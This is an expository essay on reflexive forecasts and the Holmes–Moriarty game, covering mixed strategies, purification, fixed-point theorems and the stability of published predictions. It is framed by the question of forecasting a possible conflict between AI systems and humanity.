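# Reflexive prediction and the Holmes–Moriarty paradox in forecasting conflict

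## Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a reflexive forecast changes the chance of what it predicts. An economist who publishes a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten its depositors into withdrawing their money, and a general who announces where he expects the enemy to attack has probably given the enemy a reason to attack somewhere else. A forecast of an eclipse is not reflexive, because publishing it has no effect on the moon. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy it described. His best-known illustration is Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty, with each man trying to predict the other. Most of the work since then has dealt with prices and elections rather than conflict, where some readers of a forecast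 may want it to be wrong.

Suppose an AI system could forecast a conflict between AI systems and humanity better than anyone else, and both sides read its forecast. If the forecast would still be true after they had read it, they might be able to use it to avoid a war. If not, better prediction may be less useful than it seems, at least when the predictor publishes its forecasts.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, whose power is roughly at the human level, and which can reason strategically, meaning that they anticipate what others will decide and plan around it. It defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. The AI side need not have a government and could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a faction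 in a civil war. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, because models of strategy are of little use when the sides are so unequal. Strategic reasoning matters most for a forecaster, since a side that plans around other people's decisions can also plan around a published prediction of those decisions.

### Public and private forecasts

A forecast is public if the people it concerns can read it and act on it, and private if they cannot. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew this distinction in 1954 to ask when a public forecast could come true despite people's reactions to it. In a conflict, the same forecast can be public for one side and private for the other. For example, an intelligence estimate that reaches only one government may change what that government does, while the enemy carries on as before. This section considers the case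 where both sides read every forecast.

The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast, one that publication makes more likely to come true, is a fictional bank run in the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money while they still can, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on anyone's prediction of its return.

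Merton also briefly applied the idea to war. Two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Their representatives grow estranged, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and stockpiles grow until the expectation of war has helped to cause it. Merton named no actual war, so this is only a plausible mechanism. Anyone who publishes forecasts of an AI–human war would most want to avoid helping to cause one in this way.

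A self-defeating forecast is one that publication makes less likely to come true. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a navigation service predicts light traffic on a certain route. Drivers see the prediction and switch to that route, which becomes congested. The forecast fails because drivers who want to get home sooner trust it, not because anyone wants to prove the service wrong.

A forecaster whose predictions are self-fulfilling will look more accurate than it is. Merton complained that the prophet will point to the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along. The philosopher Matthew Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) illustrates the problem with three voters, A, B and C, who each plan to toss a coin between candidates X and Y. An analyst holds the hypothesis that A will vote for X, and on that basis predicts that X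 will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. If the analyst announces the prediction and this brings B over to X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the win is only twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. If the announcement alone settles the election, both probabilities are 1 and the result is no evidence for or against the hypothesis. Kopec has other cases in which publication makes the result stronger evidence, or turns it into evidence against the theory behind the prediction, so no standard correction applies. An AI that had publicly predicted a war would earn little credit when the war came, unless someone could show that publishing had made no difference.

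### What makes a forecast reflexive

The bank and the traffic jam are easy to recognise. Saying in general what they have in common turned out to be harder, and philosophers argued about it through the 1960s and 1970s. The starting point was a definition that Buck, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1963. His example was an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price; the growers believe him and plant something else, and the glut never arrives. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the four conditions under which Buck would call a prediction reflexive. In plainer words they are:

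1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its status had been different, for instance if its author had kept it private instead of publishing it.
2. The people involved needed it to have the status it had in order to form the beliefs that moved them.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to the audience for that claim.

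The fourth condition is an odd fit for conflict forecasting. Read strictly, it seems to exclude forecasters who foresee the reaction and account for it, if everyone else foresees it too, and those are the forecasters whose prospects one would most like to know about.

Later writers mostly dropped it. In 1973 Romanos proposed a much simpler test, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way its author words or spreads it helps cause it to come true or false. Harel objects that this test is too broad. A scholar might predict how many papers will appear in a certain group of journals, publish the prediction in one of them, and be exactly right only because the total includes the scholar's own paper. Romanos's test would make this a self-fulfilling prediction, although no reader has reacted to it or even needs to have believed it.

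Harel thinks Buck's definition of reflexive prediction is too narrow. Harel cares less about whether a forecast is public than about whether the people concerned believe it. A public forecast can be ignored for years and begin to change behaviour only when its readers change their minds about the forecaster. He also objects that Buck's definition specifies "social actors", which settles in advance whether anything other than people can react to a prediction.

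In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a homing missile guided by a computer that predicts the missile will miss, sends it new instructions, and so makes its own prediction false. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the case of the wheat growers. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on a belief. Harel agrees that reacting to a belief is what matters, but he sees no reason why only humans could do it, and he lists advanced AI systems among the possible exceptions. Goldstein's AIs seem to qualify, since he defines them partly by their ability to anticipate others and plan accordingly. Both AIs and humans could therefore react to a forecast of conflict between them in ways that affect whether it comes true.

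Kopec raises a different objection, that a test of truth or falsehood misses most practical cases. He aimed it at Romanos, but it applies equally to Buck's first condition. In his example, Smith and Jones are running for president. Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If an analyst who expects Jones to win says nothing, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If the analyst announces the forecast on television, 18 extra people turn out for Jones, and he loses only if all ten coins favour Smith. The broadcast takes Jones from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory. But it does not guarantee a different result, since Jones might have won without it and might still lose with it, so a strict test of truth value would not count the forecast as reflexive.

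Kopec's remedy is to ask whether publication changes the probability of the predicted event. This is the definition given at the start of this section, and it suits war, where hardly anyone would claim more than a probability. It still covers Harel's journal paper, but that matters little here because two hostile parties will react to what a forecast predicts. A more serious difficulty is that the definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the forecaster had kept quiet, which nobody can observe. Harel suggests checking whether a theory that predicted well before people believed it began to fail afterwards. This might work for wheat prices, which move every season, but a first war between humans and AI systems would have no earlier wars of its kind to compare it with.

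The terminology is inconsistent. Grunberg complained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that writers used "reflexive prediction" for distinct phenomena. Harel prefers "reactivity", and machine learning researchers say "performativity". Karl Popper called the phenomenon the "Oedipus effect", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology.

### Forecasts that survive their own publication

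A forecast can be reflexive and still be correct. What Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the response function, R, helps show how. For each forecast x that might be published, R(x) is the outcome after people have read x and reacted.

In the traffic case, with made-up numbers, drivers believe that a side road is slow and mostly avoid it, so the trip along it takes only 10 minutes. A navigation service measures this and publishes a forecast of 10 minutes. More drivers then take the road, and the trip takes 25 minutes. If the service had published 30 minutes instead, fewer drivers would have come and the trip would have taken 15. Both forecasts are wrong. These figures follow the rule R(x) = 30 − x/2, where x is the forecast and R(x) is the resulting trip time, both in minutes. The only correct forecast is 20 minutes, which draws just enough drivers to make the trip take 20 minutes (30 − 20/2 =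 20).

A forecast of this kind is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. It is a fixed point of the response function R, a value that R leaves unchanged. The road took 10 minutes when nobody had heard a forecast, so the 20-minute forecast would have been wrong if the service had kept it private, and the 10-minute forecast was right only while it stayed private. A service that wants to publish accurate forecasts therefore has to know how drivers respond as well as how traffic is flowing now. For war, the forecast would be a probability x, and R(x) would be the chance of war once both sides had read x. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a self-consistent forecast must exist under certain conditions, but those conditions may not hold between enemies.

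Self-consistency is a limited merit in a forecast. In Merton's parable, a bank collapses if people believe a forecast that it will, and survives if they believe a forecast that it is sound. Either forecast comes true if believed, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, although depositors would prefer the second. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses modern machine learning tools to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that predictions can influence events and still match them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

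### Three things to forecast about a conflict

"A forecast of the conflict" could mean several things, and publication does not affect them all in the same way.

Some forecasts predict moves, such as "the AI side will attack the power grid first". The AI side can read this and choose another target, or its opponent can read it and guard the grid. Either reaction may make the forecast wrong, and unlike in the traffic case, the side that reacts may intend this. Harel calls a reaction "vicious" when the agent's goal is to falsify the prediction.

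Another is a forecast of the odds of victory, such as "if war broke out this year, the human side would win with probability 0.7". This is a conditional forecast of what would happen if someone took a stated action, not of whether anyone will take it. If readers decide against war after seeing the figure, their decision doesn't make it wrong, but it does make it very hard to check. Publishing the forecast can still change the odds if the weaker side responds by arming. It might also help prevent war by reducing disagreement about the chance of victory, which Goldstein counts among the main causes of war.

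The last is a forecast of whether war will happen at all, such as "the chance of war within ten years is one in five". The event it predicts is a decision, or a pair of decisions, by the people reading it. They may take a high figure as a reason to arm, as in Merton's sketch, or to negotiate, and the forecaster has to judge which they will do before choosing a figure to publish.

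## The Holmes–Moriarty regress and its solution by randomising

Morgenstern took his example of two men trying to predict each other from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent and escape Professor Moriarty. As the train pulls out, he sees Moriarty on the platform and assumes, correctly, that Moriarty will hire a special train fast enough to overtake him. Holmes's train stops only at Canterbury on the way. Each man must choose between Canterbury and Dover without knowing the other's choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he leaves the country. If he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, he survives but is still in England.

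### The regress

Holmes begins with a plan to go to Dover. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Moriarty expects Holmes at Dover, so he goes to Dover.
2. Holmes expects this, so he gets off at Canterbury.
3. Moriarty expects this too, so he stops at Canterbury.
4. Holmes expects that, so he stays on the train to Dover.

Holmes is now back at his original plan, and Moriarty has the same reason as before to go to Dover. Each step is the best reply to the one before it, so the two men can repeat the same four steps indefinitely without either making a mistake.

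Doyle's Holmes stops at step 2, gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. But nothing in the reasoning explains why Moriarty stopped at step 1, and a slightly cleverer Moriarty would have been waiting on the platform. Being cleverer wouldn't reliably help Holmes either. If Moriarty stops at step 1 and Holmes reasons to step 4, Holmes travels to Dover and dies there. He has to stop one step after Moriarty, so he needs to know where Moriarty will stop.

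A forecaster could not publish a self-consistent forecast of both men's moves either. Such a forecast would have to name a station for each man that he would still choose after reading it, and none of the four possible forecasts does. If the forecast puts both men at the same station, Holmes goes to the other one. If it puts them at different stations, Moriarty switches to Holmes's station. In the traffic example, by contrast, the navigation service had one correct forecast that it could publish.

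Morgenstern told the story in his 1928 book on economic forecasting to support his doubt that economists could predict at all. According to the economist Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, he also suggested there that the trip was unnecessary, because one could work out the loser before the start. He returned to the story in a 1935 article, which David Glasner quotes at length in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*. There, the two men might think so much that they never act, or the intellectually weaker one might give himself up at Victoria Station. Morgenstern concluded that more knowledge could not end the chain of guesses. Only "an arbitrary act—a resolution" could, but even this did not seem to him a way out, because the other man would have to foresee it too. He thought that adding more people, as in a market, would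 make matters worse.

In 1935, many economists assumed that people reached equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans fit together, through perfect foresight. Morgenstern objected that this would require people to be demi-gods, at least to one another. If economists assumed weaker foresight, they would have to specify exactly how much weaker, and he doubted that the theory would still hold once they did. He used the train story to make a stronger objection, that the assumption contradicts itself. Two people with unlimited foresight would never settle on their plans, so unlimited foresight was incompatible with equilibrium.

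Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, replied that Morgenstern's opponents, and by implication Morgenstern himself, were wrong to treat correct foresight as a precondition for reaching equilibrium. People are in equilibrium, by definition, when each person's plan rests on a correct expectation of what the others intend to do. This foresight can be modest. Brickmakers and people saving for a house need to be right about roughly how many houses the others are planning for, and about little else. On this view, the two men in the train story have nothing to foresee correctly because the story has no equilibrium, at least while each man must settle on a definite station.

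### The game in numbers

Morgenstern eventually found a way out with the mathematician John von Neumann. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) treats the journey as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one man gains the other loses. They gave Moriarty these payoffs, and Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
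|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty values Holmes's death at 100 wherever it happens, a miss that leaves Holmes in England at 0, and Holmes's escape abroad at −50.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern let each man choose at random, with probabilities he sets in advance, which is called a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who favours rock, but not one who chooses at random with equal probability for each option. The two stations in the train game are not equally valuable, so the right probabilities have to be calculated. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* goes through the calculation from Holmes's side.

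Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability p. Moriarty's average payoff is then:

- 100p if he goes to Dover;
- −50p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 150p, if he gets off at Canterbury.

Holmes wants to keep the larger of these two numbers as small as possible, because he has to assume that Moriarty will pick the better station. Raising p makes Dover better for Moriarty and Canterbury worse, so Holmes does best when the two are equal. That means 100p = 100 − 150p, so p = 0.4, and Moriarty averages 40 at either station. If Holmes went to Dover half the time, Moriarty could average 50 by going there, and if Holmes went only 30% of the time, Moriarty could average 55 by waiting at Canterbury.

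Moriarty does the same calculation. If he goes to Dover with probability q, his average payoff is 150q − 50 when Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100q when Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when q = 0.6, and the payoff is again 40. So Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes with probability 40%.

Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 by mixing in this way, and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, so the value of the game is 40. Von Neumann proved that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has such a value. He published this result, the minimax theorem, in the same year that Morgenstern first told the story. Each man's strategy is also a best reply to the other's, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

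Since the men choose independently, the probabilities of the four outcomes follow by multiplication:

| Moriarty | Holmes | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Holmes dies |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | Holmes dies |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Holmes survives in England |
| Canterbury | Dover | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Holmes escapes abroad |

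Moriarty therefore catches Holmes 48% of the time. Doyle's ending, with Holmes at Canterbury and Moriarty on his way to Dover, is the most likely of the four possible outcomes, but its probability is still below 50%.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant the mixed strategy to cover a single journey as well as repeated encounters between Holmes and Moriarty, though Glasner, on Uneasy Money, describes it as a solution for the repeated case. Carter explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their theory of expected utility for this purpose, since a player who randomises needs some way to compare gambles. In that theory, the payoffs represent which gambles a person would accept. For instance, payoffs of 100, 0 and −50 imply that Moriarty would be indifferent between letting Holmes get away within England and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of killing him and a two-thirds chance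 of losing him abroad. If the payoffs describe Moriarty's preferences correctly, averaging them makes as much sense for one journey as for a hundred, even though Holmes can die only once. This matters for war because two sides may fight only one war and still have to decide how much risk to take.

### The value of 40 and the 48% chance of death

Holmes has a 48% chance of dying, but the value of the game is 40 because it also depends on how he survives. His death scores 100, and the two ways he can survive score 0 and −50, with probabilities of 36% and 16%. The value is therefore (0.48 × 100) + (0.36 × 0) − (0.16 × 50) = 40.

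Holmes's chance of dying and Moriarty's average payoff can even move in opposite directions. Scientific American considers the case where both men toss fair coins. Holmes would then die 50% of the time, slightly more often than before, but Moriarty's average payoff would fall from 40 to 37.5, because Holmes would also escape abroad 25% of the time instead of 16%, which Moriarty dislikes more than losing him in England. The article treats the coins as worse for Holmes. That is right if he cares only about staying alive, but by the payoffs in the table he would be slightly better off. He can't count on this arrangement, though, because if Moriarty knew about Holmes's coin, he would go to Dover every time and average 50.

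The value of the game is also less sensitive to Moriarty's behaviour than Holmes's chance of dying is. If Holmes goes to Dover 40% of the time, Moriarty gets an average payoff of exactly 40 wherever he goes. But Holmes's chance of dying is 40% if Moriarty always goes to Dover and 60% if he always stops at Canterbury. The 48% figure holds only if both men randomise at the prescribed rates. Forecasting whether Holmes will live therefore requires knowing more about Moriarty than working out the value of the game does.

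Both numbers depend on payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern made up. If Moriarty's payoff when Holmes escapes abroad were −200 instead of −50, Holmes should go to Dover only 25% of the time, down from 40%, because Moriarty would guard it 75% of the time. Holmes's chance of dying would fall to 37.5% and the value of the game to 25. Slightly wrong payoffs would therefore give a forecaster slightly wrong odds. A forecaster who considered only Holmes's greater gain from escaping would wrongly expect him to try for Dover more often.

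### What a forecaster can announce

If the payoffs are right, a forecaster can publish a forecast that stays valid after both men read it. Suppose the forecast is that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes with probability 40%. Moriarty's expected payoff is then 40 at either station, so he can't gain by changing his plan, and neither can Holmes. If the forecaster instead published the station Holmes had drawn, Moriarty would go there, and Holmes, having read the same forecast, would go to the other one, making the forecast wrong.

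Randomising partly answers Morgenstern's 1935 complaint that only an arbitrary act could break the chain, and that the opponent would have to foresee that act too. Drawing lots for a station is an arbitrary act, but Moriarty can foresee everything about the draw except its result, including the exact odds, and be no better off. The solution also satisfies a version of Hayek's definition, because each man correctly foresees the other's odds, and that is enough to leave him no reason to change his plan. Morgenstern's argument still holds where the men cannot randomise or cannot keep the result of the draw secret.

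Von Neumann and Morgenstern seem not to have been entirely comfortable with the result. In a footnote they remarked that Doyle had "excusably" ignored mixed strategies, and that Holmes's complete victory in the story was somewhat misleading because the odds favoured Moriarty. By their reckoning Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when the train left Victoria. Carter found this footnote extraordinary. He pointed out that the 48% describes Holmes's prospects before the journey, and that at the end of it Holmes will be either alive or dead. Doyle's ending is consistent with game theory, and Carter thought Holmes should insist on playing the game out. He took the footnote as evidence that the two men had not yet absorbed the implications of their own theory.

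Carter's criticism may be harsh, since von Neumann and Morgenstern may have meant the phrase as a joke. But Carter has a point about the thinking behind it, because they went on to cite Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that one could name the loser before the train left. If both men use mixed strategies, no one can know the loser in advance. Holmes has a 52% chance of surviving, and no amount of thought at Victoria Station would give him a reason to surrender.

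The footnote makes a more serious slip when it also equates the odds with "the value of a play". The value is positive, and in that sense the game favours Moriarty, but he is slightly more likely to miss Holmes than to catch him. Even the sign of the value depends on which outcome is set to zero. Subtracting 50 from each of Moriarty's payoffs would change the value to −10 without changing either man's best strategy.

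### Why would anyone mix at the right rate?

This solution has a well-known difficulty. If Holmes goes to Dover 40% of the time, Moriarty's average payoff is 40 whether he goes to Dover, stops at Canterbury, or mixes the two in any proportion. He therefore has no positive reason to choose Dover with probability 60%. That figure matters only because Holmes would have a reason to change his own plan if Moriarty's rate were anything else. Holmes likewise has no reason of his own to prefer 40%. A forecaster who announces these odds is relying on both men to keep to exact probabilities that neither has any incentive to keep to. People also seldom seem to make serious decisions by tossing a coin.

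One reason to randomise is that it protects the player who does it. Von Neumann had each player assume that the opponent will discover any plan, and choose the one that limits the damage. If Moriarty settles on Dover and Holmes finds out, Moriarty gets 0. If he settles on Canterbury and Holmes finds out, he gets −50. If he instead goes to Dover with 60% probability and to Canterbury otherwise, he still averages 40 even if Holmes learns these odds. This is a good reason for a cautious player to randomise, and a stronger one when a forecaster who may know his plans is about to publish them.

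But it is a reason for a player to protect himself, and a Moriarty who felt sure that Holmes was mixing at 40% would see no need to. The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, the mixture that best protects a player is generally different from the equilibrium mixture. War is usually one of these other games, since both sides can lose from it compared with peace.

#### Small private reasons

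Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered another rationale, which game theorists call purification. He supposed that the payoffs in a game are only approximate, and that each player has small additional preferences that the other cannot see. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* summarises the procedure as disturbing the payoffs slightly, letting each player see only their own disturbance, and looking for an equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice. As the disturbances shrink towards zero, the frequencies of those choices approach the mixed strategy's probabilities. This works for almost all mixed equilibria.

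In the train game, for example, suppose each man has a slight liking for Dover, which adds between 0 and 1 to his payoff if he goes there. All values in that range are equally likely, and each man knows only his own. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover if his value is above about 0.4, and Holmes goes if his is above about 0.6. Otherwise each stops at Canterbury. Moriarty therefore goes to Dover about 60% of the time and Holmes about 40% of the time, although neither chooses at random.

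The cut-offs fall where they do because the odds shift slightly. Holmes now goes to Dover about 39.8% of the time instead of 40%, which makes Canterbury better for Moriarty by about 0.4 before he counts the sea air at Dover. A Moriarty who values the sea air at 0.7 therefore does better at Dover, while one who values it at 0.2 does better at Canterbury. Only a Moriarty exactly at the cut-off is indifferent. Holmes can't see which Moriarty he is facing, so to him Moriarty appears to be tossing a weighted coin.

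Harsanyi's argument removes the need for deliberate randomising, and it seems realistic that people have small reasons their enemies don't know about. It does less to explain how the players arrive at the right odds. If Moriarty mistakenly believed that Holmes went to Dover 41% of the time, he would always go there, because Dover would look better to him by 2.5, far more than any liking for the sea air could offset. At 39% he would always choose Canterbury. The smaller the private reasons, the more exactly each man has to know the other's odds. Purification also makes the uncertainty depend on facts about the players, which a forecaster might in principle discover, whereas nobody can discover the result of a coin toss before it happens.

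#### Odds as beliefs

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) adopts a reading of mixed strategies, which it traces in part to Harsanyi, in which nobody randomises. Holmes picks a definite station, and the 40% is the probability Moriarty assigns to Holmes having picked Dover. The 60% is likewise Holmes's belief about Moriarty.

They proved that in a two-player game these beliefs must form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other player is rational, and knows what the other player believes about him. "Rational" here means only that a player does what is best given his beliefs, and "knowing" something means giving it probability 1.

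The train game illustrates the proof. Suppose Moriarty thinks that Holmes might go to either station. He knows that Holmes is rational, so each station must be a best choice for Holmes, given what Holmes believes. Both can be best only if Holmes is indifferent between them, which requires Holmes to believe that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 60%. The same reasoning from Holmes's side shows that Moriarty must believe that Holmes will go to Dover with probability 40%.

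Neither man can be certain where the other is going. If Moriarty were sure that Holmes was going to Dover, Holmes would know this and expect Moriarty there, so a rational Holmes would not go. Moriarty can work this out, so he could not have been sure. The argument still uses the regress, but the reasoning now ends by ruling out certainty instead of continuing indefinitely.

On this account the indifference objection largely disappears, since neither man has to randomise at a particular rate. But both men need to know a great deal. Moriarty has to know exactly how likely Holmes thinks Moriarty is to go to Dover, and Holmes has to know exactly how likely Moriarty thinks Holmes is to go there. *Epistemic Game Theory*, a handbook chapter on this line of work, describes the assumptions needed for equilibrium as often very strong and expresses doubt that they can justify the concept. Aumann and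 Brandenburger showed by example that none of their conditions can be dropped, and they needed further ones for three or more players. The players' beliefs must differ only because they have had different information. Those beliefs must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A conflict among several governments and several AI factions would have to meet these stricter conditions.

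A public forecast could help the two men know each other's beliefs. If both read the same odds and trust them, and each knows that the other does too, each knows what the other believes about him. Private estimates, however accurate, would not give them this knowledge.

The theorem describes what Holmes and Moriarty believe, not how often they choose each station, and it would hold even if Holmes had decided on Canterbury weeks ago. In that case Holmes, who knows his own choice, would put his chance of dying at 40%. If he had chosen Dover, he would put it at 60%. An onlooker who knows neither man's choice, and is as unsure about each of them as his enemy is, would put it at 48%. That onlooker would be calibrated only if people in Holmes's and Moriarty's positions chose the two stations about as often as their enemies expect, and the proof does not guarantee that they do.

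## When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's claim that an authoritative forecast of human behaviour must make itself false had no formal answer for about 25 years. Then Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts from the same year, proved that such a forecast can be right. In both proofs, people can read the forecast and react to it. As long as their reaction doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

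### The fixed-point theorem

Suppose a forecast x, such as a probability or a candidate's share of the vote, and the outcome R(x) must both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then by the theorem there is at least one forecast x* for which R(x*) = x*.

The proof follows the gap between the outcome and the forecast, R(x) − x:

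1. If the forecast is 0, the gap is R(0), which can't be below zero.
2. If the forecast is 1, the gap is R(1) − 1, which can't be above zero.
3. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the gap changes without jumping, so it must equal zero somewhere along the way. The forecast at that point is correct.

Step 3 is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it with a diagram of Simon's, a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

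Simon considered two ways voters might react to a forecast. In a bandwagon effect they move towards the forecast leader, and in an underdog effect they move towards the other candidate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a candidate would get 60% of the vote with no forecast or with a forecast of a level race. Each point above 50% in the published forecast then wins her another half a point, so if the forecast is x, her share of the vote is R(x) = 0.6 + 0.5(x − 0.5). If a pollster publishes the private figure of 60%, she gets 65%. If the pollster allows for this and publishes 65%, she gets 67.5%. Only a forecast of 70% comes true. If there were instead an underdog effect that took away a quarter of a point for each point above 50%, that forecast would be 58%.

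The theorem guarantees only that this number exists, so the pollster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would need to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the bandwagon example trusted the pollster only half as much, so that each point won the candidate a quarter of a point, the forecast of 70% would produce a vote of 65%, and the correct forecast would have been about 63%. The correct forecast depends on the level of belief, and Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn it.

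Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic. They thought the main difficulties of predicting social events were those of private prediction, because anyone who could overcome them could also find a correct public forecast. That inference seems hasty for conflicts, because a private forecast requires knowing what people will do, while a public one also requires knowing what they would do after reading each forecast one might publish. A government close to war may have good reasons to hide how it would respond to a forecast of attack, whereas voters have little reason to hide how a poll would affect them.

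Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This result is about markets and may not carry over to two hostile powers, but it suggests that more data won't necessarily make it easier to publish a correct forecast.

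#### Are choices continuous?

The other assumption, that R has no jumps, has drawn more criticism. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once. In a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement titled *In short*, Barrow (1998) objected that this theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. For example, a voter can't move 3% of the way from one candidate to another.

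Jumps in R hardly matter in a large electorate if voters switch at different points. Each switch changes the result by one vote in millions, so some forecast will be right to within about a vote. But if a third of the voters all plan to desert a candidate as soon as the forecast puts her above 50%, R falls by a third at that point and may jump over the diagonal. In a conflict, where a handful of people may make the decision, the jumps could be even larger.

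One reply to Barrow is that a forecast of conflict gives a probability, and probabilities can vary smoothly even if choices can't. Whether they do depends on how people behave, which no theorem can settle. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a similar complaint about Simon, arguing that he misapplied Brouwer's theorem and that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. This seems right at least about continuity, since Simon's mathematics applies only once somebody has shown that people respond gradually.

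### The train game as a response function

The train game shows what happens when they don't. Let q now be the published chance that Holmes gets off at Canterbury. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs, Moriarty prefers Dover if q is below 0.6 and Canterbury if it is higher. Suppose he believes the forecast and acts on it, and Holmes expects him to.

If the forecaster publishes 0.3, Moriarty goes to Dover, so Holmes gets off at Canterbury every time, not 30% of the time. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, Moriarty stops at Canterbury and Holmes always goes on to Dover. So R(q) is 1 for every forecast below 0.6 and 0 for every forecast above it. On Simon's diagram, the line runs along the top of the square until 0.6, then jumps to the bottom and continues to the right-hand edge. The jump takes it across the diagonal without touching it.

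A forecast of exactly 0.6 comes true only if both men randomize at the equilibrium rates, even though each is indifferent between his two options. If Moriarty went to Dover without randomizing, for example, Holmes would certainly get off at Canterbury.

Real people would probably react less sharply. Moriarty might half trust the forecaster, or each man might have small private reasons for preferring a station, as Harsanyi supposed. A convenient formula for a gradual response is

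R(q) = 1/(1 + exp(k(q − 0.6))),

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The number k sets how sharply the two men react. With k = 2, the chance that Holmes gets off at Canterbury falls gently from 77% if the forecast is 0 to 31% if the forecast is 1. With k = 10, it falls from nearly 100% to about 2%, and most of the drop comes close to 0.6. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how people in this position respond.

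Both versions of R are continuous, so each has a self-consistent forecast, about 0.53 for k = 2 and about 0.57 for k = 10. The forecast approaches the game-theoretic value of 0.6 as the response gets sharper, reaching about 0.596 at k = 100.

### Existence and stability

A forecaster who doesn't know R might try to find the self-consistent forecast by trial and error. The forecaster publishes a number, sees how often Holmes gets off at Canterbury over many trips, publishes that frequency as the new forecast, and so on. The results depend heavily on k:

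| Revision | Forecast if k = 2 | Forecast if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.997 |

With k = 2, the forecaster starts far from the right answer but settles on it within a few revisions. With k = 10, the forecaster starts almost exactly at the right answer, but the revised forecasts end up swinging indefinitely between about 0.02 and 0.997, both of which are nearly as wrong as a forecast can be.

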